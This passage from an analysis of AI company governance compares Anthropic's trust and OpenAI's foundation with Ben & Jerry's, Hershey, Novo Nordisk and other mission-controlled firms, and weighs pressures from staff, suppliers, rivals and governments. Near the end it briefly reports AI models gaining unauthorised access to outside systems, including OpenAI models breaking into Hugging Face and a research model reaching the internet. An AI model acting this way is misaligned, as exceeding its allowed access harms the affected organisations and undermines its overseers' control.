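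### Evidence of the trust's influence

The trust has elected directors, including a majority in April 2026, which is the clearest evidence that it matters. It is harder to find a decision that Anthropic would have made differently without the trust.

The most interesting case in which the trust may have influenced Anthropic is the limited release in 2026 of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities. According to press reports, the trustees played a part in that decision. If they pressed a reluctant company to restrict a valuable product, the trust did what its designers hoped. But the trustees have no authority over releases, so they could only have given advice or influenced directors. Anthropic's founders had their own reasons for caution and might have restricted the model anyway. The evidence of the trustees' influence is weaker than Kolter's testimony about OpenAI,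 in which a named official described two formal requests for delay.

Anthropic has since given the trustees a regular place to comment in public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures the company against five goals, the first of which is to solve the technical problems of AI safety. Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year, although Delaware law requires only a statement to shareholders every two years. The company's assessment takes up twelve pages, followed by two pages of commentary from the trust. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". The trustees' commentary will be most useful in a year when they disagree with the company's assessment and say so in print.

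## What older mission-controlled companies show

OpenAI's present structure dates from October 2025, and Anthropic has been listed only since November 2026, so it is too early to know how either would handle a long conflict between mission and profit. Some older companies have operated for decades with a controlling foundation, a trust or a board charged with protecting the mission. Among them, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's is the closest parallel to the AI developers.

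### The bargain at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. The company went public in 1984, but the founders kept control through two classes of stock and used that control to pay livable wages and oppose growth hormones in dairy farming. By 1999 the shares had lost nearly half of their peak value. The consumer goods company Unilever bought the business in 2000 and agreed to share power over it to get the deal.

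Vermont law lets the shareholders of a *close corporation* limit its board's powers by agreement. Ben & Jerry's took this form and had a board of 11. Unilever named two directors, including the chief executive. The other nine were independent and chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed. The table is based on Fried and Reiter, who describe the agreement in detail.

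| Matter | Who decided under the 2000 agreement | Later dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors | The directors say Unilever ousted one in 2025; Unilever says he resigned |
| Money, staff and operations | The chief executive | He changed the company's 2021 statement on Israel |
| Social mission and brand integrity | The board | It ended the Israeli licence |
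| Choice of independent directors | The independent directors | A new owner imposed term limits in 2025 |
| Charitable giving | The board, for at least ten years | Unilever stopped funding the company's foundation in 2025 |

Ben & Jerry's passes the usual test for a mission-controlled company, because Unilever could not replace most of the board. But controlling a board matters only as far as the board has power over the company, and these directors could not hire the chief executive, spend the company's money or give orders to its staff.

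The agreement listed 11 priorities for the social mission, mostly about sustainability, support for nonprofits and cooperatives, and opposition to growth hormones and genetically modified ingredients. The mission could evolve as long as it stayed consistent with its history. The company's articles described the mission as both "progressive" and "nonpartisan".

For about twenty years the two sides kept their quarrels private. According to the directors, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after they objected that the closure would devastate the local economy.

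### The dispute over sales in Israel

Avi Zinger, an Israeli licensee, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's since the late 1980s in Israel and the territories Israel has controlled since 1967. In 2020 the independent directors, then chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Zinger kept selling there. Israeli law bars companies from discriminating between customers by location, so he could hardly stop selling in the settlements without also stopping in Israel.

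On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors had not agreed to that promise. They could decide the company's position on its brand but did not control its website, and they disowned the promise in a separate statement to NBC.

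Most of the backlash fell on Unilever. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion of market value, around thirty times the $326 million it had paid for Ben & Jerry's. It isn't clear how much of that loss the dispute caused, because Unilever also published disappointing results at about the same time. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, puts the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion, but that longer period included more of Unilever's other troubles, such as its unpopular bid for the drug company GSK's consumer health business.

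In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him permanent rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the Ben & Jerry's brand and everything else he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. Ben & Jerry's directors could veto uses of the trademark that damaged the brand, but the clause covered actions "by the CEO", and this time Unilever had acted. The directors sued in July, after the deal had closed. A judge refused to suspend the deal because they had not shown irreparable harm, even though the merger agreement stated that a breach would cause such harm.

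The directors won some concessions in a settlement that December. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million in two instalments to human rights groups that Mittal would choose with its consent. It also agreed to buy from Palestinian almond growers, and later set the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years. The parties soon disagreed over the choice of groups, and an arbitrator ruled in March 2024 that Unilever had reasonably rejected the first groups. In November 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had withheld payments and censored the company's statements on Gaza. They later added a claim about criticism of President Trump. Unilever denied censoring the company.

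### How a new owner cleared the board

In December 2025 Unilever separated its ice-cream brands into a new listed company, Magnum. As the separation took effect, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years. The limit applied to past service, so Mittal and two others had to leave. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. That left two directors on the board, both appointed by the owner.

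The 2000 agreement protected the independent directors from removal by the owner, but a new eligibility rule had the same effect as removal. A mission guardian therefore needs a veto over both dismissals and changes to the qualifications for the job.

The directors are still contesting the change, but in August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in their lawsuit and part of an eighth (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*, 2026). He held that the merger agreement did not let the independent directors or the company's foundation sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors can still sue in their own right to challenge the new eligibility rules and claim the missed payments. So the agreement made nine people responsible for the mission without clearly giving them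 the right to enforce it in the company's name.

Days later, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors, with backgrounds including civil rights, environmental justice and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). It also plans to replace its charitable foundation. Cohen argues that the company added the directors improperly and that the changes undermine the social mission's independence, while the company says the appointments give it the governance the merger agreement requires (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

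*Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026) reports that the existing foundation will suspend operations on 31 December 2026 unless a court restores its funding. The owner's argument is about accountability. *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute* (Alfred, 2026) notes that Unilever's audit had found conflicts of interest and poor financial control at the foundation. Magnum has also accused Mittal of fostering a toxic culture, and Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation.

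In October the founders were exploring another way to separate the brand from Magnum, through a deal with an executive of the investment firm KKR (KSL's *Ben & Jerry's explores deal with KKR executive*). Cohen was still campaigning against Magnum in December.

### Why guardians might do too much

Fried and Reiter use this history to criticise the idea of guardians who can overrule investors. A company that installs them must believe that it should serve society as well as its investors, that directors chosen by investors will not serve both, and that independent guardians will. Fried and Reiter mainly dispute the last belief.

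A company can pay its managers in shares, so that they gain when its value rises. It cannot similarly reward guardians for benefiting society, because that goal is too open-ended to measure. If investors also cannot replace the guardians, whom Fried and Reiter call "agents without principals", nobody can punish them for doing the job badly.

That freedom may lead directors to do too little, as critics usually fear, but it also lets them pursue a cause in a way that hurts both investors and the cause. Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" and the risk of it *Ben & Jerry's risk*. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end sales of its ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories, but by 2022 a licensee whose rights had been due to expire could sell it there permanently.

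They find the same pattern in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, after which several safety-minded researchers left to start competing companies. By this count, guardians endangered or harmed investors and defeated their own aim at two of the three companies that have had them.

The third is Anthropic, where shareholders had the power to end the trust. Fried and Reiter expect the threat of such an override to make guardians back down before investors use it. They accept that it also makes guardians weaker and more likely to do too little. They think investors would hesitate to use an override when humanity was really in danger, partly for fear of public criticism or government action. That assumes investors can recognise the danger in time, and they may be no better at this than the guardians when the technology is new.

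They predict that few companies will install guardians without an override. In an interview for Gioino's article, Fried said that even Anthropic's version might need to work for 10 or 15 years before others copied it. According to the article, two people who left OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, did not give their new companies any guardians.

### How strong is the evidence?

Fried and Reiter acknowledge that three companies are very few and that guardians may work well elsewhere. Only two of the three had guardians whom investors could not remove, and both arrangements broke down. If such arrangements failed at one company in four, there would be a 6% chance that both would fail, and if they failed at one in two, a 25% chance. A failure rate near 100% would also fit the evidence, so two cases are too few to show how common the problem is.

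Ben & Jerry's went about 21 years before its conflict became public, and OpenAI's for-profit business went more than four years before its own did. OpenAI has since gone another three years without a repeat. The two companies have therefore had two breakdowns in roughly 28 company-years, or one every 14. That rate might be tolerable for an ice-cream maker, but it is worrying for a company that must handle dangerous technology safely for decades.

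Whether guardians defeated their own aims depends on what those aims were. Fried and Reiter concede that OpenAI's directors may have dismissed Altman for reasons other than safety, and that Ben & Jerry's directors may have been pursuing personal politics, but argue that the damage was the same whatever the motive. This is true of the harm to investors, but if the directors had other goals, their actions did not backfire just because they failed to advance the mission.

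They also argue that a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict was never part of Ben & Jerry's historical mission. If so, the directors went beyond a fairly specific mandate, and the trouble came less from an open-ended mission than from the lack of a quick way to decide what the mandate covered. OpenAI's undefined category of "safety and security" decisions leaves a similar gap.

The other half of the claim, that the directors made matters worse by their own standards, is fair but somewhat overstated. Zinger already sold ice cream in the territories, and without the dispute he might well have had his licence renewed repeatedly. His position improved, but the sales would probably have continued either way. The directors also obtained promises worth at least $25 million for causes they supported. Fried and Reiter count those promises as part of the cost to Unilever, since the directors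 had used their power to hold up its business.

A bigger difficulty is that both cases drew attention because they went wrong. If guardians quietly persuade managers to drop a harmful plan, researchers may find no evidence of it. The factory that stayed open in 2008 is known mainly because the directors mentioned it in a lawsuit years later. Nobody has counted the harms that guardians prevented at any of these companies, so nobody can compare them with the harm guardians caused.

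The value of guardians also depends on the size of the possible harm. Suppose the guardians of an AI developer delayed a model and cost its investors $10 billion, about what Unilever lost in 2021. The delay would pay for itself if it removed a 1% chance of a $1 trillion accident, so guardians could be worthwhile even if they were wrong most of the time. Stopping the sale of ice cream could never prevent a loss on that scale, so a bad record at Ben & Jerry's is weak evidence about whether guardians are worth their cost at an AI developer, though it is better evidence about how guardians lose.

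On that question the history supports a different reading from Fried and Reiter's. They treat Ben & Jerry's directors as fully insulated from investors, and the directors did cause Unilever great trouble for four years. But the owner found a way around their veto, stopped funding their foundation and eventually changed the rules on who could serve, all without a formal override. Fried and Reiter mention the last point in a footnote and reply that the legality of the change is still in dispute. If the courts uphold it, the directors were never as secure as they seemed. (Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a related arbitration.)

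### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Many older companies controlled by a foundation or trust have avoided this kind of breakdown. Fried and Reiter leave these companies out of their count because the companies' missions rarely require them to give up profit.

The chocolate maker Hershey is the best-known American example. A charitable trust that supports a school for disadvantaged children holds about 80% of the votes and can choose every director. The trustees must keep the school funded, so their interests are largely the same as those of the outside shareholders.

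Even so, the trust ran into a serious conflict in 2002. More than half of its wealth was in Hershey shares, and in July its trustees announced that they would explore selling the company to diversify. The share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Employees and local residents protested, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to block a sale temporarily. In September the trustees voted ten to seven to reject a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley, and the share price fell back to $65. Klick and Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that abandoning the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust itself.

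The sale would have made both the school and the investors richer. It threatened the workers and townspeople, who had no rights under the trust but could vote in the coming election. Pennsylvania later changed its law to require trustees in this position to consider the local community. An attorney general who supervises a charity can therefore protect people whom its founding documents do not mention. This power might help the public in a dispute over AI safety, but it could equally help a local employer or a politician's supporters.

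The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk is a more recent test. Its controlling foundation owns about 28% of the equity but has about 77% of the votes, through shares that each carry ten times the usual votes. The foundation exists to give the company a stable basis for its business and to fund medical research, hospitals and other good causes. It needs Novo's dividends to pay for most of its giving.

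By 2025 Novo had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in the market for obesity drugs, and its share price had fallen by more than half from its peak the year before. The foundation wanted to replace much of the board quickly, but the board preferred a slower change. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced they would leave. The following month shareholders elected the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo, to chair the company's board as well.

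Outside investors could not have stopped the foundation, but they had no reason to fear that it would give up profit for a mission, because it was acting much as an activist fund might have. The episode shows that foundations are not always passive owners. But this one was trying to improve the company's commercial results, so its actions do not show that a foundation would act as firmly to stop a profitable but dangerous product.

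### Bosch, Zeiss and Patagonia

The German engineering group Bosch separates votes from profits almost completely. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of the equity but has no control rights. Another body, the Industrietreuhand, has 93% of the votes, and the founder's descendants have the other 7%. The foundation spends its dividends on public causes. The Industrietreuhand oversees the business, and there are no stock market investors who can demand a higher return.

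This arrangement did not stop Bosch from contributing to a public harm. Bosch supplied engine-control units to Volkswagen and other carmakers that cheated on emissions tests for their diesel cars. In 2019 German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million for negligent supervision. Bosch's controllers could have been more careful than a company under pressure from shareholders, but someone still had to notice what customers were doing with its products.

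Zeiss, the German optics company, shows how a foundation-owned company can raise outside money without giving up control. The physicist Ernst Abbe created the foundation that owns it in 1889, and the foundation's statutes forbid it to sell the company. In 2016 Zeiss agreed to sell 24.9% of its semiconductor subsidiary to ASML, a Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines, for €1 billion. ASML depended on the subsidiary's lenses and mirrors, so it had a strong interest in the subsidiary's long-term success. An AI developer could sell part of a subsidiary in the same way, but the mission guardians would need to ensure that their vetoes covered the subsidiary too.

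The mission of Patagonia, the clothing company, conflicts with profit more often. In 2022 the founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave the voting shares, 2% of the total, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. They gave the other 98%, which have no votes, to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends its dividends on environmental causes.

The trust can put the environment ahead of sales without taking money from anyone who invested for a return. If Patagonia stopped using a profitable but polluting fabric and lost $10 million, Holdfast would have about $10 million less to give away. Holdfast might object that it could have done more good with the money, but it can't vote to replace the board. The two bodies are unlikely to disagree for now, because the Chouinard family guides both of them and the company, but their independence will matter more when the family steps back.

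### Do foundation-owned companies last longer?

Denmark has so many foundation-owned companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, that researchers can compare them with others. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and several colleagues have done most of this research. In their Danish data, a foundation-owned company had about a 60% chance of surviving for 40 years, compared with about 10% for other companies. The foundation-owned companies also borrowed less and changed their managers less often. Thomsen's earlier research on Denmark's largest companies in the 1980s and early 1990s, and on those listed in Copenhagen, found that foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as others.

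The profitability result is useful because mission-controlled companies should, in theory, do worse. Nobody with a personal stake can sell the company or keep its profits, so managers might become lazy. Low borrowing helps explain these companies' survival, since a company with little debt can get through several bad years and could also get through an expensive safety delay.

But founders usually create a foundation only once their company has done well, and this could produce much of the gap in survival. Suppose 100 companies start up, 16 are healthy enough after some years for their founders to hand them to foundations, and ten of those 16 last 40 years. If the other 90 fail, the survival rate is 10% for the whole group and 62.5% for the foundation-owned companies, even if foundation ownership had no effect. A foundation that refuses to sell also prevents takeovers, which can end a company's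 separate existence even when the business hasn't failed. Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing companies of similar size, age and industry, but they cannot fully account for a founder's reasons for giving a company away.

Hansmann and Thomsen compared foundations and found that companies performed better where the foundation kept more distance from the business, for instance by having separate directors. This is again a correlation, but it is a reason for concern about OpenAI, where most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. None of these studies measured harm to outsiders.

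### When the mission costs investors money

These companies differ in how often the mission requires a financial sacrifice and in who bears the cost. If mission bodies own a fraction *m* of the equity and a cautious decision reduces the company's value by *c*, the other owners lose (1 − *m*)*c*. The table uses OpenAI's ownership in October 2025 and a decision that costs $1 billion.

| Company | Equity owned by mission bodies | Loss to other owners | Does the mission often conflict with profit? |
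| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patagonia | 100% | None | Yes |
| Bosch | 94% | $60 million | Seldom |
| Novo Nordisk | 28% | $720 million | Seldom |
| OpenAI | 26% | $740 million | Potentially |
| Anthropic | 0% for the trust | $1 billion | Potentially |
| Ben & Jerry's | 0% | $1 billion | Sometimes |

The foundations at Novo Nordisk and OpenAI own similar stakes, but Novo has a steadier relationship with its investors because its foundation seldom has to choose between its purpose and the company's profits. Patagonia regularly has to make that choice, but no outside investor loses money as a result. Ben & Jerry's had both a mission that could conflict with profit and an owner that wanted a return. It was also a small part of Unilever, so its directors' decisions could cost Unilever far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Magnum is smaller than Unilever, but it faces the same problem.

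OpenAI and Anthropic also combine outside investors with missions that may require large sacrifices. Their investors bought shares in companies that had disclosed this, whereas many Unilever shareholders had probably never thought about the board of its subsidiary Ben & Jerry's. A conflict should therefore surprise OpenAI's and Anthropic's investors less, though the disclosure wouldn't reduce their losses.

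The AI developers could not easily copy Bosch or Patagonia, which were established, profitable businesses when their founders' families gave them away. The €1 billion that Zeiss obtained from ASML is less than 1% of what Anthropic expected to keep from its listing and the private sale alongside it. As long as AI developers need outside money on that scale, their guardians will sometimes have to impose losses on the people who supply it. Guardians who control the budget and can go to court in the company's name will be much better able to do this than the directors of Ben & Jerry's were.

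## Pressure from staff, suppliers and rivals

People who can replace a company's board can order a delay, but they cannot force engineers to stay, cloud companies to supply computing power or customers to wait. OpenAI's directors faced this limit in 2023, when their staff threatened to leave. Suppliers, rivals and governments can put similar pressure on a company even if they have no votes in it.

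### Staff and suppliers who own shares

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, the economists who argued that companies should serve their shareholders' welfare, also described how a listed company can lose its mission through what they called *amoral drift*. A bidder can offer a high price for the shares because it plans to drop a costly safeguard. Small shareholders may dislike the plan, but they sell because they know their few shares won't decide the outcome and so don't feel responsible for it. Directors who expect such a bid drop the safeguard themselves to keep their jobs. The remedies that Hart and Zingales suggest, such as super-voting shares and boards like those of charitable foundations, take power away from ordinary shareholders.

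*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic used these remedies to guard against the wrong people. Both were private companies without scattered shareholders, and the greater danger came from *superstakeholders*, meaning employees and suppliers who also have a large stake in future profits. Unlike shareholders, who can sell their shares if they are unhappy, superstakeholders can withdraw work or computing power that the company cannot replace.

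Owning shares also changes what employees want. Suppose a risky product launch has an even chance of tripling a company's value or destroying it. An engineer who receives only a salary could lose their job and has little to gain. An engineer who also owns $2 million of shares may well favour the launch, because the shares would end up worth either $6 million or nothing, an average of $3 million. Similarly, a supplier that is owed cash wants its customer to survive, but owning shares in that customer would give it a reason to favour risk.

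When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the two groups the company most needed, its employees and Microsoft, both wanted him back. Employees had been expecting to sell some of their shares to outside investors, but after the dismissal some of those investors began pulling out and considered valuing the shares at zero. The sale went ahead after Altman returned, at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Microsoft was both an investor and the supplier of OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had once said that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI.

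The note describes its account of these events as partly speculative. Employees may have signed the letter to protect their shares, out of loyalty to Altman, or because the board had explained so little. Staff can also push a company towards caution. In 2018 thousands of Google employees petitioned against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google chose not to renew it. Many of the petitioners presumably owned Google shares too, but one contract made little difference to the share price. Staff are probably a weaker safeguard when caution threatens most of their savings.

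Employees who worry about safety tend to leave one at a time, which puts much less pressure on a company than a joint threat to quit. *Not For Private Gain* describes significant turnover among OpenAI's safety staff. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

The Harvard note describes two ways to change these incentives. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. The note suggests that an outside body such as Anthropic's trust judge the results, since a board that had drifted from the company's mission could manipulate the measures. It also cites research on similar bonuses for social and environmental goals, which found that companies set targets their executives nearly always met. Such awards usually pay out after three years, but some dangers might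 take decades to appear, and few employees would wait that long for their pay.

The other option is to pay staff and suppliers in cash, which a company could raise by selling unusual kinds of debt. One type of bond would not have to be repaid if the company met its social goals. Another would convert into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting the existing owners. Both would cost shareholders money if the company drifted from its mission, but few investors would buy them on the scale that AI developers need.

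### What investors will pay for

The law professor Roberto Tallarita doubts that any structure can solve this problem. As Matteo Gatti summarizes the argument in a review of Tallarita's 2023 article for the legal scholarship site Jotwell, investors and managers will find any gaps in the limits on profit. If there are no gaps, investors will put their money into companies that are vaguer about whether they can make a profit. A strict structure also doesn't bind people who leave. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, which could have given it much of what made OpenAI valuable without paying OpenAI's shareholders.

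The history of OpenAI and Anthropic supports part of this claim. Investors made some of their money conditional on OpenAI removing its profit caps, but they bought Anthropic's shares without getting control of its board, seemingly because Anthropic had not capped their profits. Investors may therefore accept a mission guardian more easily than a profit cap, at least while the guardian has not yet cost them much.

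Tallarita still sees a role for corporate governance. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes his advice to "strike an alliance with the profit motive" by making safety profitable. He also wants directors who see the risks differently from the developers and give the job enough time. But he thinks boards cannot deal with the worst case. Control rights determine who decides what to do about an unforeseen problem, which would not help if nobody could switch the AI off any more. He therefore wants governments to regulate catastrophic risks from AI much as they regulate nuclear and biological hazards.

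### A six-month delay at Anthropic

AI developers order computing power long before they know what they will earn from it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports from the company's amended listing papers that Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion, or about 8%, falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that an earlier version of the papers left another $150–175 billion of estimated payments out of its total.

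Customers have promised Anthropic much less. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion in future contracted revenue, though it has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a multi-year minimum.

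Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter. Suppose revenue would grow by 20% in each of the next two quarters if Anthropic released a new model on schedule, but stay flat if it held the model back for six months. Suppose also that half of the year's $70.7 billion falls due in those six months.

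| Over six months | Release on schedule | Six-month delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $44.9 billion | $34.0 billion |
| Payments due | $35.4 billion | $35.4 billion |
| Left for wages and other costs | $9.5 billion | −$1.4 billion |

The delay costs Anthropic $10.9 billion in revenue, and the payments use up everything it still earns. Its margins were already thin. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the third-quarter loss followed an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

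But Anthropic could easily afford such a delay now. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion before the listing, which raised about $117 billion more. The lost revenue is around 4% of that total. Even if all revenue stopped for six months, the payments would use only about 14% of the total. The payments are also not entirely fixed. Sean (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. Anthropic could also use idle chips for research.

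The pressure will grow, though. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total by the end of 2030. After the first year's $70.7 billion, that leaves $381 billion over 39 months, or about $117 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Anthropic will have to expand quickly to cover these payments, and the cost of a delay will rise with them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. That leaves some room for a safety delay, unless demand is weak at the same time.

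### Suppliers that own shares without votes

Besides Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, Anthropic named the chip companies AMD, Broadcom and Micron and an affiliate of the chip manufacturer TSMC as buyers of the non-voting stock it sold alongside its public offering. Some of these companies have other sources of influence. Broadcom, for example, supplies computing equipment, offers Anthropic loans to help pay the rent on that equipment, and now owns about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock, according to Zinner.

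AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as its chips reached delivery and deployment milestones. It bought half at the listing, and the rest still depends on the milestones. Google could be asked for another $10 billion of financing, subject to conditions. Contracts also set out what happens if Anthropic misses a rent payment. Zinner notes that the existence of such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

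Google's interests are particularly mixed. It owns about 13% of Anthropic, so a 1% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Google roughly $2 billion. Anthropic also owes Google at least $121.3 billion for computing power, so Google has reason to want Anthropic to stay solvent. But Google sells its own AI models, and could win customers if Anthropic held back a model.

SpaceX is an even more awkward supplier, because its founder, Elon Musk, controls it and its AI business competes with Anthropic. FutureSearch estimates that SpaceX's chips would cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month once all of them were delivered in December 2026. Three months at that rate would cost more than the $5.6 billion Anthropic spent on all its computing in the second quarter. As of June, either company could end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to PitchBook (2026). If those terms still apply, Musk could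 force Anthropic to replace a large part of its computing power within three months, and Anthropic's trustees could not stop him.

### When a rival takes the business

Delaying a release protects the public only if no competitor releases something similar in the meantime. Fried and Reiter expect "unguarded" companies to rush into profitable opportunities that companies with mission guardians give up. They think guardians at one or two companies will do little for society unless guardians become common across the industry.

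In the earlier example of two developers, a six-month delay cost $200 million and spared outsiders $500 million of expected harm. Suppose that, with probability *p*, a rival releases an equally flawed model and takes all the customers. The delay then prevents 500(1 − *p*) million dollars of harm on average, which exceeds its cost only if *p* is below 60%. If the rival is certain to release a more dangerous model that would do $700 million of harm, the delay makes outsiders $200 million worse off.

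The argument that a rival will release a model anyway is dangerous because every developer can use it. Five companies might each prefer that nobody released a certain model, yet all release it because each expects the others to. They may also overestimate how quickly a rival will catch up, since that belief justifies doing what is profitable.

Safety policies already reflect this concern. In 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to pause development by itself if its safety measures were not ready, explaining that stopping alone would not help if others carried on. Mowshowitz drew the same conclusion from Anthropic's listing papers, which treat slowing development as a matter for the whole industry. Both companies have mission guardians, and the guardians did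 not prevent these policy changes.

### When the customer is a government

Governments can punish a company's refusal in ways that no investor can. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department designated it a *supply-chain risk*, a label intended mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. This threatened Anthropic's business with both the department and defence contractors. OpenAI meanwhile reached its own agreement with the department and said the agreement contained similar limits. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee reviewed that contract.

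Anthropic sued, and in March a judge temporarily blocked part of the government's action. On 27 August a federal court in Northern California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The ruling offers some protection to a company that refuses a government demand, whoever controls the company. But it came about six months after the dispute began, and a smaller company might have run out of money by then. Even if a court stops a government from retaliating, it might not make the government buy from the company again.

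The trust and the founders' votes could not protect Anthropic from the designation, but they made it harder for investors to replace the people who had refused. That may have made it easier for those people to keep refusing.

### Does the controller make a visible difference?

OpenAI provides the clearest recent examples of a company slowing itself down. In August 2026, as its Astra model approached the most dangerous level of hacking ability, OpenAI paused some training and testing. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, ten days after announcing new safeguards. Not For Private Gain attributes the pause to OpenAI following its own safety framework rather than to an order from the Foundation.

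OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Afterwards OpenAI removed live internet access from its frontier training and built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These pauses show that OpenAI will interrupt valuable work after a serious failure, but they lasted days or weeks, so they are little evidence of whether it would accept a six-month delay. The delays that the Foundation's committee requested are better evidence of the controller's influence, but their length is unknown.

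OpenAI's written commitments moved in the other direction. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law and a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. The new framework leaves out the commitment to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of capability, says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, and mostly covers models that OpenAI has released to others. The California law allows penalties for breaking the new framework, which makes it easier to enforce than the stricter promises in the older one.

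The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. The table gives the panel's grades from December 2025, before Anthropic and SpaceX went public, and an example of how each company's safety framework has developed.

| Company | Controller | Grade | A change to its framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Trust and founders | C+ | Dropped its promise to pause alone (2026) |
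| OpenAI | Nonprofit | C+ | Allowed weaker safeguards if a rival lacks them (2025) |
| Google | Founders, voting together | C | Added risks from manipulation and from models that resist control (2025) |
| SpaceX (then xAI) | Founder | D | Adopted a final framework three months after its own deadline (2025) |
| Meta | Founder | D | Published its first framework, promising to stop work on models of critical risk (2025) |

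The two mission-controlled companies did best, but this is weaker evidence for mission control than it looks. There are ten ways to pick two companies from five, so the mission-controlled pair would take the top two places one time in ten even if control had no effect on safety. The two are also not independent examples, since former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Grades vary widely among the founder-controlled companies, with Google's closer to OpenAI's than to Meta's. No company in the table is investor-controlled, so the grades provide no evidence about that model.

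The companies also differ in ways that could easily matter more than who elects the board. Google can pay for a delay out of its advertising profits, while OpenAI needs new investors. Founders who fear AI are more likely to set up a trust, so a company's good record may come from their beliefs rather than from the trust. Ideally, researchers would follow a company whose controller changed while its leaders, finances and products stayed the same. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring is the closest case, but the company's models became far more capable over the following year, and any change in its conduct could be a response to those new capabilities.

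Serious failures have occurred under more than one kind of controller. Not For Private Gain reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and describes OpenAI's incident as the most serious of the three.

### Outside audit

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, argued in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, even at a company designed to govern itself, and that governments must therefore play an active part. They also warned that badly designed rules could burden small companies and protect large ones. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the dismissal, rejected their account of events at OpenAI and pointed to the WilmerHale review.

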